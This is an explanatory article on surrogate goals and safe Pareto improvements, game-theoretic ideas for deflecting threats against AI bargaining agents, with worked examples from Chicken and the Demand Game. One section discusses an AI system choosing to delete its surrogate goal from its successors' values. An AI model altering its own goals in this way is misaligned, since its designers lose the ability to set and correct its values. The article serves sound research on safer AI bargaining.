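# Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements: redirecting threats so that carrying them out does little harm

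## How threats do harm, and why some are carried out

A surrogate goal is an added goal of preventing some outcome that does no real harm. Someone gives it to an agent so that anyone who wants to coerce the agent will threaten the harmless outcome instead of a harmful one. If the agent refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, the damage is small. The general theory behind this is that of safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to the way parties bargain that leave every party at least as well off, however they would otherwise have bargained. Both ideas come from game theory, and most people who work on them have AI systems in mind, since such systems may come to negotiate for people and may be able to commit to a course of action more firmly than a person can.

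In this literature, a threat is an announcement that one will harm another party, at some loss to oneself, unless that party meets a demand. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*. Alice announces that she will spend $100 on negative advertisements about Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Alice is the threatener and Bob is the target. If Bob leaves, he makes a concession. If he stays and Alice buys the advertisements, she has executed the threat, and both end up worse off than if she had never made it.

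If the advertisements would bring Alice enough customers to pay for themselves, she would run them anyway, and telling Bob about them would be a warning rather than a threat. *Extortion and trade negotiations* sets out the sequence as a tree. The extorter either leaves the victim alone or makes a threat, the victim surrenders or resists, and if the victim resists, the extorter either carries out the threat or drops it. For this to be extortion, surrender must be the extorter's best outcome and must leave the victim worse off than being left alone. Carrying out the threat must be worse for the extorter than dropping it. It must also leave the victim worse off than being left alone, which distinguishes extortion from hard bargaining over a trade, where a seller who walks away leaves the buyer no worse off than before. In practice the two are hard to tell apart, because both are negotiations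 over a payment that spares both sides a worse outcome.

### Two losses from one threat

In an example with invented numbers, a threatener demands 50 from a target. If she carries out the threat, she loses 10 and he loses 100. He gives in with probability 0.4, and she carries out the threat whenever he refuses.

| What happens | Threatener | Target |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 |
| Threat, and the target gives in | +50 | −50 |
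| Threat, refusal and execution | −10 | −100 |

The threatener gains 0.4 × 50 − 0.6 × 10 = 14 on average, so she has reason to make the threat. The target's expected loss is 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 100 = 80. Of this, 20 is concessions that the threatener receives, and the other 60 is harm from carrying out the threat, which benefits nobody. Adding the threatener's own expected loss of 6 from carrying it out, the threat destroys 66 in total for her gain of 14.

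She also expects to carry out this threat more often than not, but it is still worth making. She stands to gain five times what she stands to lose, so a threat is worthwhile whenever the target's chance of giving in is above one in six. *Factors of extortion scenarios* lists a high ratio of potential gain to potential loss among the conditions for extortion to work well, along with a threat that hurts the target much more than the threatener (here, 100 against 10).

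### Why anyone carries out a costly threat

Once the target has refused, the threatener in the example can walk away with 0 or carry out the threat and lose 10. Carrying it out will not undo the refusal. If nothing else mattered, no sensible threatener would ever do it, every target would know this, and threats would not work. Daniel Ellsberg worked on this problem during the Cold War. RAND's *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* describes his framework, a table in which the victim resists or complies and the threatener accepts or punishes, and notes that a threat is usually somewhat implausible from the start because carrying it out would hurt the threatener. She can make it more believable by binding herself irrevocably, by putting up a forfeit that she loses if she backs down, by leaving the victim unsure what would be rational for her, or by being or appearing irrational. A forfeit of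 15 would be enough in the example, because she would then lose 15 by backing down and 10 by carrying out the threat.

Making threats believable in these ways also makes it more likely that somebody executes one. This happens most simply when the target misjudges the threatener. Suppose he loses 50 by giving in and 100 if he refuses and she follows through. Refusing then makes sense for him if he puts the chance of execution below one half. If he thinks she is bluffing when she has in fact committed herself, he refuses and she executes the threat. The threshold depends heavily on the stakes. *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* uses a case in which the target starts with 10,000, keeps 9,000 if he gives in and keeps nothing if the threatener follows through. Refusing then makes sense only if he thinks the chance of execution is under 10%, so refusals should be far less common.

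Threats can also be carried out because both sides committed in advance, even if neither was foolish. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict between powerful AI systems, gives an example in its 2026 research agenda. Two AI systems can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource, but each can verify the other's commitment only after a delay. Both may therefore lock in 60% before either sees what the other has done. The demands add up to 120%, and neither successor can back down. Each system could instead make its commitment conditional, insisting on 60% only if the other has not made an incompatible demand. The Center doubts that this is enough, because a system might keep its commitment unconditional if it expects a counterpart who sees the escape clause to exploit it by demanding more.

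*Research priorities for preventing threats*, an essay on the researcher Tobias Baumann's website, gives an argument that better prediction would keep threats from being carried out. A threatener who can predict the target perfectly will foresee either that he gives in, so she never has to carry out the threat, or that he refuses, so she never makes it. A reader's comment below the essay points out that the threatener can instead commit to threatening regardless, and make that commitment credible by declining to look at how the target is built. A target who means to refuse every threat can make his commitment credible in the same way. Being able to inspect the other side may even make matters worse. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* observes that if agents can verify each other's decision procedures, aggressive commitments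 become more credible and therefore more tempting, though cooperative commitments become verifiable too.

A threatener can also gain from carrying out a threat if doing so builds her reputation. Suppose that news of one executed threat raises the chance that her next target gives in from 0.4 to 0.6. Her next threat is then worth 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 10 = 26 to her instead of 14, and the extra 12 exceeds the 10 she lost by carrying out the first. A target who expects many threateners can likewise accept a loss of 100 today so that later threateners put his chance of giving in below one in six and leave him alone. When both parties have reputations to protect, each has a reason to hold out that has little to do with the 50 in dispute.

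### The game of Chicken

Game theorists study this kind of standoff with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. The version below comes from *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026). Player 1 picks a row and Player 2 picks a column. Each cell gives Player 1's payoff, then Player 2's, and higher numbers are better.

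| | Dare | Swerve | Concede |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dare** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| **Swerve** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

Player 2 has a third action, Concede, which always gives her a payoff of 0. Swerve gives her 1 if Player 1 dares and 3 if Player 1 swerves, so it is better for her than Concede whatever Player 1 does. In game theory terms, Swerve strictly dominates Concede. The standard assumption is that a sensible player never uses a strictly dominated action, so analysts can remove Concede and study the remaining game.

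The remaining game has no dominated actions, so they look for a Nash equilibrium, which is a combination of choices such that neither player could gain by changing only their own. If Player 1 dares and Player 2 swerves, neither wants to change, because Player 1 gets 5 and would get 3 by swerving, while Player 2 gets 1 and would get −9 by daring. The same holds with the roles reversed, and each player prefers the equilibrium in which the other one swerves. In a third equilibrium, each player dares with probability 1/6. On average, they then crash once in 36 games and each gets about 2.67 per game.

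The table doesn't determine which of these equilibria the players will reach, and if each plays for the one they prefer, they crash. Game theorists call this the equilibrium selection problem. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, illustrate it with two countries that both want an oil-rich desert and leave the decision to expert commissions. They argue that even brilliant strategists may not always settle on the same equilibrium, and if the commissions don't, the countries go to war. Oesterheld and Conitzer add that even if players in a symmetric game should expect the symmetric random equilibrium, real games need not be symmetric, and in many of them it is unclear which equilibrium the players should choose.

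The running example has much the same structure if both sides fix their policies before they meet. The threatener can commit to making a threat and carrying it out if he refuses, or she can make no threat. The target can have a policy of giving in or of refusing. If he gives in, she gains 50 by committing. If he refuses, she does better not to threaten. Once she has committed, he loses 50 by giving in and 100 by refusing. So in one equilibrium she threatens and he gives in, and in another he refuses and she makes no threat. She prefers the first and he prefers the second. If each commits to the policy from their preferred equilibrium, she carries out the threat, which leaves her with −10 and him with −100.

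The players can find it hard to agree on something better than a crash. Whether a deal is an improvement depends on what would have happened without it, and they disagree about that. An outcome is a Pareto improvement on another if it makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. Both swerving, at 3 each, is a Pareto improvement on the crash, but not on the outcome in which Player 1 dares and gets 5. Suppose someone proposes a coin toss to decide who dares and who swerves, which is worth 3 to each player on average. Both gain compared with the random equilibrium, which is worth 2.67 to each. But if each player expects the other to swerve, each expects 5 and turns the coin toss down. Sauerberg and Oesterheld add that the players have reason to hide what they really expect, since claiming to be sure that the other will swerve is a bargaining move.

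### Why the executed threat gets the attention

In the running example, execution accounts for 60 of the target's 80, but the numbers are invented and others would give a different share. A better reason for singling out execution is the way a threatener picks what to threaten. The target can hand over only something he has and the threatener wants, but the threatened act need not be valuable to anyone. She picks it because he wants to prevent it, and the more he cares, the better the threat works. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI alignment researcher, argued that if an advanced AI represents human values in full and is open to extortion, the worst possible outcome by those values is also the most effective threat against it. In *Separation from hyperexistential risk* (2017), he worries that this could make outcomes worse than everyone's quick death more likely.

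Baumann is concerned with s-risks, the risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. His *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* describes a hypothetical AI system that controls large financial resources and has learned what humans want. Another AI system trying to extort it might threaten the most effective violations of human preferences, such as killing people. Baumann acknowledges that concessions are also a problem, since a malicious agent could use what it extorts to become more powerful, and he says this needs separate work. But he thinks that preventing threats from being carried out against what people actually value would already help a great deal.

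*Research priorities for preventing threats* calls threats one of the most plausible ways for s-risks to come about, but it lists as an open question whether serious threats will be made and carried out at all. It also suggests that extortion is held back today mostly because it is illegal. The law would offer limited protection if future threateners were beyond the reach of any court. Because the likelihood is unsettled, the case for working on executed threats rests mainly on how bad the outcome could be, and much less on any estimate of how often it would happen.

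### Where the idea came from

Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in 2016, in unpublished work at the Center on Long-Term Risk, according to the centre's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Baumann, who credits a conversation with Oesterheld, wrote the first public account in 2017 and coined the name. His post won $2,000 in a contest for AI alignment research held in late 2017 (Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano, 2018, *Announcement AI alignment prize winners and next round*).

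Yudkowsky reached a similar idea independently, in an article last updated in December 2017. He considered adding a term to an AI system's goals so that the worst possible event would be the existence of a piece of paper with a particular string of characters on it. Extortionists would then threaten to produce the paper. But he thought this would fail, because the system would have a motive to delete the term from its successors.

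Baumann wrote several follow-up posts in 2018 and 2019 on the difficulties of implementation and on what happens when the parties are uncertain or hold private information. Oesterheld and Conitzer then developed the formal theory, presenting a short version at a conference on autonomous agents in May 2021 and publishing the journal version in October 2022. They broadened the idea and called it "safe Pareto improvements". They started from the difficulty that Chicken illustrates and asked what the parties could agree to without first agreeing on how the game would otherwise have gone.

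## What a surrogate goal is and what it must satisfy

Baumann explains the idea with a target who wants to make money but cares even more about staying alive. A threatener could demand money from him by threatening to kill him. Before anyone does, the target changes his goals so that he also cares strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. The sphere would hurt nobody, but a threatener who knows about the change can now demand his money by threatening to make one. If he refuses and she makes it, he is still alive.

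The target starts with a utility function U, which gives each outcome a number for how good it is by his values. He replaces U with U′ = U + V, where V is zero in nearly every outcome and strongly negative if the sphere exists. U′ still includes U, so he would still respond to a death threat.

Oesterheld and colleagues define the idea more precisely, for an AI agent (the delegate) that bargains on behalf of a principal. A threatener wants something the delegate holds, and she can take an action Y that harms the principal and that she would otherwise have no reason to take. The principal picks another action, Z, which does the principal no harm and is exactly as bad for the threatener as Y. The principal then makes the delegate care as much about preventing Z as about preventing Y. Preventing Z is the surrogate goal. A threat to do Z is a surrogate threat, and a threat to do Y is an original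 threat. In the advertising case, Y is Alice spending $100 on hostile advertisements about Bob's business, and Z is Alice burning $100. Either action costs her $100, but burning the money doesn't harm Bob's business.

Since Y and Z take her the same resources and work equally well, Alice has no reason to prefer the harmless threat. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that the principal could give her one by making the delegate slightly less likely to give in to original threats. But some threateners may overlook the surrogate goal, perhaps through incompetence, and make the original threat anyway. They would then face a delegate that is less likely to give in than it would have been without the surrogate goal. The principal can also give Alice a reason to prefer the harmless threat by having the delegate care slightly more about the surrogate goal than about the original goal.

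### What changes in the running example

Suppose the target in the running example adopts a surrogate goal and the threatener threatens that goal instead. She still loses 10 if she carries out the threat, and he gives in just as often. Her expected gain is therefore still 0.4 × 50 − 0.6 × 10 = 14. His expected loss falls from 80 to 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 0 = 20, all of it from concessions. The only waste left is the 6 she expects to lose by carrying out the threat.

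This counts his loss by his original values, U. By his new values, U′, the surrogate outcome is as bad as losing 100, so he still expects to lose 80. He needs to value it this way so that he gives in as often as before. He benefits only because the surrogate outcome is less bad by U than by U′.

The calculation works for any chance of giving in:

| Chance that the target gives in | Threatener's gain, with or without the surrogate | Target's loss from an original threat | Target's loss from a surrogate threat |
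|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 90 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 14 | 80 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 38 | 60 | 40 |

The target therefore doesn't need to know which row he is in. He would need to know if he offered the threatener money to leave him alone, because she would accept anything above 2 in the first row and nothing below 38 in the last. Oesterheld and colleagues list this as one advantage of surrogate goals, since a fixed payment works only if the target can judge how the threatener would otherwise have behaved.

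### Staying out of the way in ordinary life

An agent that changes its goals will usually achieve its original goals less well, because it will put effort into something else. A surrogate goal should therefore make no difference unless someone makes a threat.

Baumann first suggests choosing an outcome so rare that it never comes up. Platinum spheres of that exact size don't occur naturally, and the target could make the outcome rarer still by specifying a temperature or a complicated shape. Burning money is a worse choice in this respect because people sometimes do it for their own reasons. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of an agent that wastes its principal's resources campaigning against art installations in which artists burn banknotes to protest against capitalism.

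Alternatively, the surrogate goal can be inactive until someone makes a threat, so that the target minds a sphere only if somebody makes it as the result of a threat. The agent would then leave the artists alone, but it would have to recognise threats reliably. It shouldn't react to a bush fire that "threatens" a house with money inside. It also shouldn't give in when someone threatens to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, which harms neither the principal nor the surrogate goal. Oesterheld and colleagues included both kinds of case in their tests.

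Baumann thinks threats are especially difficult to distinguish from trade. Suppose a foundry already makes platinum spheres for paying customers and offers to stop if the agent covers its lost profit. This offer is a trade, since the foundry would make the spheres anyway. If the agent mistakes it for a threat, the agent will pay to prevent something harmless. But if the agent ignores everyone who claims to have a business reason, a threatener who makes that claim would find that surrogate threats don't work and return to threatening the agent's original goals.

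An agent that never acts on its surrogate goal in ordinary life also gives observers little evidence that it has one, as Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*.

### Keeping the surrogate separate, and letting it grow

A surrogate goal of preventing murder would be useless to a target who fears for his life. A threatener could still threaten to kill him, and carrying out that threat would violate both goals and do all the original harm. Baumann therefore wants the surrogate goal to be as independent of the original goal as possible.

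Even then, the threatener can threaten both together. Suppose the target counts the sphere as a loss of 100 and the threatener wants to demand 150. He has no reason to pay 150 to prevent a loss of 100. If she also threatens to kill him, which he counts as another 100, paying is worthwhile. Baumann notes that caring more about the sphere than about death isn't enough to prevent this, since a threatener may want her threat to be as large as possible.

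A threat to create a single sphere can't be scaled up, so a threatener who wants to raise the stakes has to threaten something else as well, such as the original goal. Baumann proposes making the target mind larger spheres more, with no upper limit. The threatener can then threaten to create a larger sphere instead of threatening the original goal.

The surrogate threat must also cost the threatener as much as the original. The sphere in Baumann's example would contain nearly 900 kg of platinum, which most threateners couldn't afford, so they would go back to threatening his life. Writing a particular string of characters on paper, as in Yudkowsky's version, costs almost nothing. In the running example, a free surrogate threat would raise the threatener's gain from 14 to 20 and make threats worthwhile however rarely the target gave in. Baumann calls a surrogate threatener-neutral if it leaves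 threats exactly as attractive as before.

### Changing the response without changing the values

An agent doesn't strictly need new values to redirect threats, because the threatener cares only about how the agent responds. It is enough for the agent's bargaining policy to be what the Center on Long-Term Risk calls concession-equivalent. This means that, for any demand, the agent is as likely to give in to a surrogate threat as to an equally credible original threat, where the threatener's losses from carrying out the two threats are in a fixed ratio. Usually the threatener would lose only very slightly more by carrying out the original threat than by carrying out the matching surrogate threat.

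A larger ratio makes the surrogate more attractive to her. Suppose she would lose 8 by carrying out the surrogate threat and 10 by carrying out the original, and he responds to both in the same way. Her expected gain is then 0.4 × 50 − 0.6 × 8 = 15.2 from the surrogate threat and 14 from the original. The Center suggests a larger ratio when the threatener isn't sure the policy is genuine, to compensate her for the risk of relying on it. With a ratio close to one, she prefers the surrogate threat only slightly, and neither side has much reason to change its demands.

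An agent with such a policy doesn't care about platinum or banknotes, so it will never campaign against an art installation. The disadvantage is that when someone makes a surrogate threat, the agent knows it would lose 50 by giving in and nothing by refusing, so it gives in only because it has committed itself to the policy. An agent with a real surrogate goal would want to prevent the threatened outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues worry that a language model may be less likely to give in if it recognises a surrogate threat, because carrying out the threat wouldn't harm its user.

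Concession equivalence also assumes that each response to an original threat has a counterpart under the surrogate threat. This is easy when the target can only give in or refuse. But a business facing hostile advertisements could also prepare a positive campaign to offset the damage. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that the analogous response is unclear if the threatener burned her money, since there is no damage to offset. They suggest measuring how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat, which would avoid matching individual responses.

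### How it differs from refusing, bluffing and capping losses

A target who could convince everyone that he never gives in would do better than one with a surrogate goal. The threatener in the running example would leave him alone, and he would lose nothing instead of 20. But if she didn't believe him, or had already committed to her threat, he would lose 100. If he succeeded, she would lose her expected gain of 14, and Baumann fears that threateners might punish such commitments to discourage them. They would aim the punishment at the target's original goal, because that is all he cares about when deciding whether to commit. A surrogate goal gives the threatener no such motive, because it leaves her no worse off. Baumann still thinks refusal may be valuable, and he suggests adopting a surrogate goal first, so that any punishment for later refusals falls on the surrogate.

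The target could instead bluff, claiming to dread platinum spheres while caring nothing about them. If the threatener believed him, she would threaten to make one, he would refuse, and she would lose 10 and gain nothing. Because the bluff works only at her expense, she has good reason to investigate, and if she sees through it she will go back to threatening his life. A target who really has the surrogate goal doesn't need to deceive her about it.

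Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher whom Baumann cites, proposes cutting off the utility function at a certain level. All outcomes below that level then count as equally bad, so a threatener gains nothing by threatening anything worse. Suppose the target in the running example counts no loss as more than 60. Giving in still counts as a loss of 50, so he now gives in only if he thinks the chance that she will carry out the threat is above five in six, rather than one in two. The cap changes how he bargains, whereas a surrogate goal is meant to leave that unchanged. If she carries out the threat, he still loses 100 by his original values, and he would have no reason to stop that loss from growing to 1,000. Baumann leaves open which approach is better.

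### Human precedents

People can't easily change their own goals. Baumann thinks a society might instil an arbitrary new goal in its next generation if everyone cooperated, and he suggests in a footnote that people may already have something like a surrogate goal. Many people react strongly when someone burns a flag or a holy book, and their reaction might be a surrogate for concern about the success of their country or religion. He says this interpretation is debatable and that people presumably didn't choose the surrogate consciously.

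Flag burning meets part of the definition, because people care a great deal about an act that does no material harm, but it fails most of the rest. Burning a flag takes almost no resources, and a government that would give up territory to avoid an invasion would not do so to save a flag, so an aggressor has no reason to threaten the flag instead. People also work to protect flags when nobody has made a demand, which is the interference that Baumann wants to avoid.

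The Center on Long-Term Risk names single combat and counting coup as historical precedents for safe Pareto improvements in general, though it says they differ in important ways. In single combat, two armies each send a champion and agree to accept the result. This avoids a battle but may change who wins, because the side with the larger army may not have the better fighter. That side would then have a reason to insist on a battle.

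The story of the two countries and the oil-rich desert includes a closer parallel to a surrogate goal. Oesterheld and Conitzer have each country send its leader to claim the desert without an army. Both countries instruct their commissions to treat a clash between the leaders as if it were as bad as war. Each commission then has the same reasons as before to press its claim or hold back, but if both press it, nobody dies. Unlike the champions, the leaders don't settle who gets the desert by fighting. The Center describes this as something like a surrogate goal on both sides.

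In counting coup, a practice among Native peoples of the North American Plains, a warrior won honour by touching an enemy and getting away. To the extent that a touch was as humiliating as a wound, it had the same effect without the injury. But the practice mainly served to earn prestige. It would fit the definition of a surrogate goal only if warriors had threatened enemies with a touch to extract concessions, and if those enemies had conceded as readily as they would have to avoid a wound.

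### Surrogates whose violation would do good

Baumann also considers choosing a surrogate outcome that would be excellent by the target's original values. The agent tries to prevent this outcome, so threateners threaten to bring it about. If carrying out the threat were worth +100 to the target in the running example, his expected result would be −0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 100 = +40, so he would gain on average from being threatened.

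The obvious danger is that an agent with the surrogate goal of, say, preventing a cure for a disease would obstruct medical research. Baumann thinks a dormant surrogate might solve this, but he calls the whole variant particularly brittle. A commenter below his post suggests instead making a wonderful future count as terrible only if there is a platinum sphere nearby. The agent could then work towards the wonderful future and keep it free of spheres. The commenter adds that anyone who can specify a nearly ideal outcome has enough information to specify the worst one too, and that early AI systems shouldn't contain that information.

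Another difficulty is that the threatener must be able to produce something worth 100 to the target at a cost of only 10 to herself. If she can, the target would ordinarily do better to buy it from her, so the variant makes most sense when the two sides can't agree on a price.

Armstrong offers a related construction in response to Robert Miles, who asked whether any utility function leads to good outcomes when a system maximises it and avoids bad ones when a system minimises it. Armstrong picks two excellent outcomes, values one at 1 and the other at −1, and values everything else at 0. Under some assumptions about which mixtures of outcomes are possible, a system that maximises or minimises this function ends up at an excellent outcome.

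### Many agents with overlapping goals

The examples so far have one threatener and one target. Suppose the target has relatives who also want him to live, and each of them adopts a different, unrelated surrogate goal. A threat to kill him puts pressure on the whole family, while a threat to make his sphere puts pressure only on him. A threatener who wants money from all of them may therefore prefer the death threat. Oesterheld and colleagues describe the same problem with three players, where an original threat against one player also affects a third, but a simple surrogate threat does not.

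If the whole family adopts the same surrogate, the death threat loses this advantage. But people whose goals only partly overlap have reason not to share a surrogate. A distant acquaintance who adopted the family's surrogate would have to respond to every threat against it, including threats that would previously have concerned only the family.

Baumann's solution is to assign surrogates that overlap as much as the original goals do. Close relatives would have nearly the same surrogate, acquaintances would have surrogates that overlap a little, and strangers would have unrelated ones. He describes this as an isometric (distance-preserving) mapping from the space of original goals to the space of surrogate goals. A threat against any surrogate would then put pressure on the same people as the threat it replaces.

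He doesn't know how agents would agree on such a mapping. They can easily get different surrogates by using long random numbers. To get matching ones without communicating, they would need a Schelling point, an option that everyone would pick independently because it stands out, and nothing makes one platinum sphere stand out from another. Some agents might also have reason to depart from the mapping, either because they may face fewer threats with an unusual surrogate or because sharing a common one may give them powerful allies who can forbid threats against it.

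Because the details are hard to specify, Baumann considers having the agent care about whichever surrogate goal it would choose if it could work everything out. But a threatener who can't work out what that goal is, and doesn't expect to be able to later, will probably threaten the original goal instead.

### Would the agent keep its surrogate?

Yudkowsky considered and rejected his version of the idea mainly with a different danger in mind. He argues that an AI system's design should be far from any that could lead to a fate worse than death. A system that explicitly represents everything humans value is, in his view, too close, because an error that reversed the sign of its goals would make it seek the worst outcome by human values. He therefore considered making the system treat the piece of paper as the worst outcome of all. If a cosmic ray then flipped the sign, the system would fill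 the universe with such papers, which is no worse than filling it with paperclips.

He rejects this because the resulting goals are not reflectively consistent, meaning that a system with these goals would choose to have different ones. The system would realise that nobody would produce the paper if its goals didn't single the paper out. The best way to achieve its goal of preventing the paper would therefore be to leave the paper out of its successor's goals. Baumann adds that the system might instead protect its surrogate with another surrogate, then protect that one with a third, and so on.

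By its modified values, U′, the agent in the running example expects to lose 80 from a surrogate threat. A second surrogate would reduce this loss to 20, just as the first did for the original goal, so the agent has a reason to add one. By its original values, a further surrogate does no harm as long as the threatener keeps up with the changes. If she loses track, she may return to the original threat.

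Deleting the surrogate is more dangerous because it exposes the original goal again. But if the threatener returns to the original threats, the agent still expects to lose 80, since it minds both outcomes equally, so it gains nothing from the deletion. In Yudkowsky's version, the agent minds the paper more than anything else, so it gains by deleting that surrogate even if extortionists return to their original threats. An agent's incentive to drop its surrogate therefore depends on how much more it minds the surrogate outcome than the original one, and on whether it expects threats to stop. A commenter on Baumann's post adds that other agents might punish it for dropping the surrogate if they saw this as an unfair way to improve its bargaining position.

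Yudkowsky considers fixing this by choosing as the surrogate an event that humans don't care about but that would happen at least once without anyone threatening it. Deleting the surrogate goal would not prevent the event, so the agent would have a reason to keep caring about it. The event would have to be easy to prevent, and the agent would have to spend little effort preventing it. Even so, this effort would interfere somewhat with the agent's other goals, which Baumann wanted to avoid by choosing a rare outcome. Yudkowsky would rather not give an early AI system a full representation of human values, and would instead have it avoid any impact that its operators haven't approved. A commenter on his article doubts that this is possible, because a system that learns what people value also learns what they want to avoid.

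Baumann thinks the objection can be overcome. His first reply is that the agent can commit to making no further changes, for instance by valuing the preservation of its modified goals as an end in itself. He credits Johannes Treutlein with the point that a complete ban may be a mistake if the agent later discovers other good reasons to change. A commenter on the post adds that an agent that can't edit its goals might look for the nearest permitted alternative, such as making decisions in a way that resists extortion, or even ending its own existence to escape the threats. Replies to the comment suggest letting the agent adjust only how much it minds the spheres, within limits, and choosing surrogates that are as hard for a threatener to violate as the things the agent originally minded most. The agent would then end its existence under extortion roughly only where its original values would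 also have justified doing so.

A surrogate goal that stays dormant until someone makes a threat may also help. Until then, the agent still has its original goals, and Baumann sees no reason, given those goals, for it to remove the trigger.

His other reply concerns agents that use updateless decision theory. Such an agent follows whichever policy, or complete plan for what to do in every situation, is best overall, rather than choosing the best action each time it faces a decision. If the best policy by U is to respond to threats against the sphere as an agent with U′ would, it does so while keeping U throughout, so it has no added goal to delete and nothing new to protect with a second surrogate. It must be able to follow the policy when someone threatens to make the sphere, even though it would lose nothing by its own values if it refused at that point. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes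 the argument that such agents don't need commitments in the usual sense, but it counts the resolution to decide this way as a commitment in itself.

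## Safe Pareto improvements defined

In the running example, a surrogate goal reduces the target's loss no matter how often he gives in. Oesterheld and Conitzer extend this idea to other games.

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's theory, each principal has a delegate play the game for it and, by default, tells the delegate to play as well as it can. The principal trusts the delegate's judgement more than its own and doesn't know what the delegate will do. The theory assumes that a delegate pursues whatever goals its principal gives it, whereas economists who study delegation usually worry that delegates will pursue their own interests.

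A principal can change the default instructions by forbidding some actions, changing the payoffs that the delegate tries to maximise, or both. The new payoffs can even be unrelated to what the principal wants. The instructions are public and binding, and one principal's instructions can depend on the other's. The delegates then choose their actions simultaneously. They can't make further commitments or pass the decision to delegates of their own.

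Let Γ be the original game and Γˢ the game that the delegates play under the new instructions. Let Π(Γ) and Π(Γˢ) be the outcomes they would reach in each. Γˢ is a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) on Γ if, for every principal and with certainty,

u(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ u(Π(Γ)).

Here u measures how good an outcome is by the principal's original values, even if the instructions contain different payoffs. The definition allows ties, so an unchanged game is an SPI on itself. An SPI is strict if it has some chance of making at least one principal better off.

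An SPI must never leave anyone worse off, so raising everyone's average payoff isn't enough. Oesterheld and Conitzer set this high standard because they assume the principals can't assign probabilities to what their delegates will do. The equilibrium selection problem makes the outcome hard to predict, and a principal that could predict it would have little need for a delegate. Even without probabilities, a principal can prefer the new game if, under every theory of how the delegates play, the principal does at least as well as in the original game.

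The Prisoner's Dilemma has an easy SPI. In this game each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If the principals are sure that both delegates would defect, they can both gain by jointly forbidding defection. The theory is more useful when the principals don't know what would happen by default.

### The Demand Game

Oesterheld and Conitzer's main example is the dispute over the oil-rich desert, between countries they call Aliceland and Bobbesia. Each country's parliament is a principal, and its expert commission is the delegate. A commission has four options:

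- Invade: send the army to take the desert.
- Defend: give up the desert but raise an army to protect the country.
- Claim: send only the country's leader to demand the desert.
- Yield: neither demand the desert nor raise an army.

Each cell gives Aliceland's payoff, then Bobbesia's.

| | Invade | Defend | Claim | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Invade** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Defend** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
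| **Claim** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Yield** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

A country with an army can invade a country without one, so both Invade and Defend give Aliceland more than Claim or Yield, whatever Bobbesia does. The same is true for Bobbesia, so Claim and Yield are strictly dominated. Oesterheld and Conitzer's first assumption is that delegates never play strictly dominated actions, and that removing these actions doesn't change how they play the rest of the game. By default, then, the commissions choose between Invade and Defend. This game resembles Chicken, and if both invade there is a war.

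The parliaments' new instructions rule out armies and set the payoff for a clash between the two leaders at −3 each, the same as for a war. The commissions therefore play this game:

| | Claim | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| **Claim** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **Yield** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The numbers are the same as in the Invade and Defend part of the original table. The second assumption is that delegates play games with the same structure in the same way. A commission that would have invaded now claims the desert, and one that would have defended now yields. The parliaments can therefore compare the results case by case, using their real payoffs:

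| Original outcome | New outcome | Payoffs before | Payoffs after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both invade | Both claim | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Aliceland invades, Bobbesia defends | Aliceland claims, Bobbesia yields | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Aliceland defends, Bobbesia invades | Aliceland yields, Bobbesia claims | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both defend | Both yield | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Each country gains 4 if there would have been a war, and nothing changes otherwise. The average gain is therefore four times the chance of war, and the parliaments don't need to know that chance. If each commission would have invaded with probability 1/4, as in the game's symmetric random equilibrium, there would have been a war one time in 16. Each country's average payoff would then rise from 0.75 to 1.

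The parliaments have to change the payoff for a clash as well as forbid armies. If they only forbade armies, each commission would do better to claim than to yield, whatever the other did, because a clash between leaders is really worth 1 to each country. Both would claim, and each country would get 1. But Aliceland might have got 2 by default, if its commission had invaded and Bobbesia's had defended. Disarmament alone could therefore leave one country worse off, so it isn't an SPI.

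### How outcomes of two games correspond

The argument depends on claims about how play in one game relates to play in another, which Oesterheld and Conitzer call outcome correspondences. These claims can be imprecise. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) gives the example that if one game would end in outcome a, another would end in either a′ or a″. A correspondence can also match an outcome with nothing, which means that the outcome never happens.

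Correspondences can be chained. In the Demand Game, the first assumption links the original four-action game to the game with only Invade and Defend, and the second links that game to the one with Claim and Yield. Together they link the original game to the Claim and Yield game. Correspondences also work in reverse, so an analyst who knows what the delegates would do in the Claim and Yield game can infer what they would have done in the original.

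Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a new game is an SPI exactly when there is a correspondence from the old game to the new one that never makes a principal worse off. Finding such a correspondence therefore proves that a game is an SPI, but justifying any SPI requires some claim about how delegates would play both games.

Their second assumption requires an exact definition of "the same structure". Two games are isomorphic if their actions can be paired so that each player's payoffs in one game equal that player's payoffs in the other, multiplied by a positive number and then shifted by a constant. This rescaling doesn't change how the player ranks outcomes or gambles over them. For instance, doubling all of Aliceland's payoffs and adding 4 gives its commission no reason to act differently.

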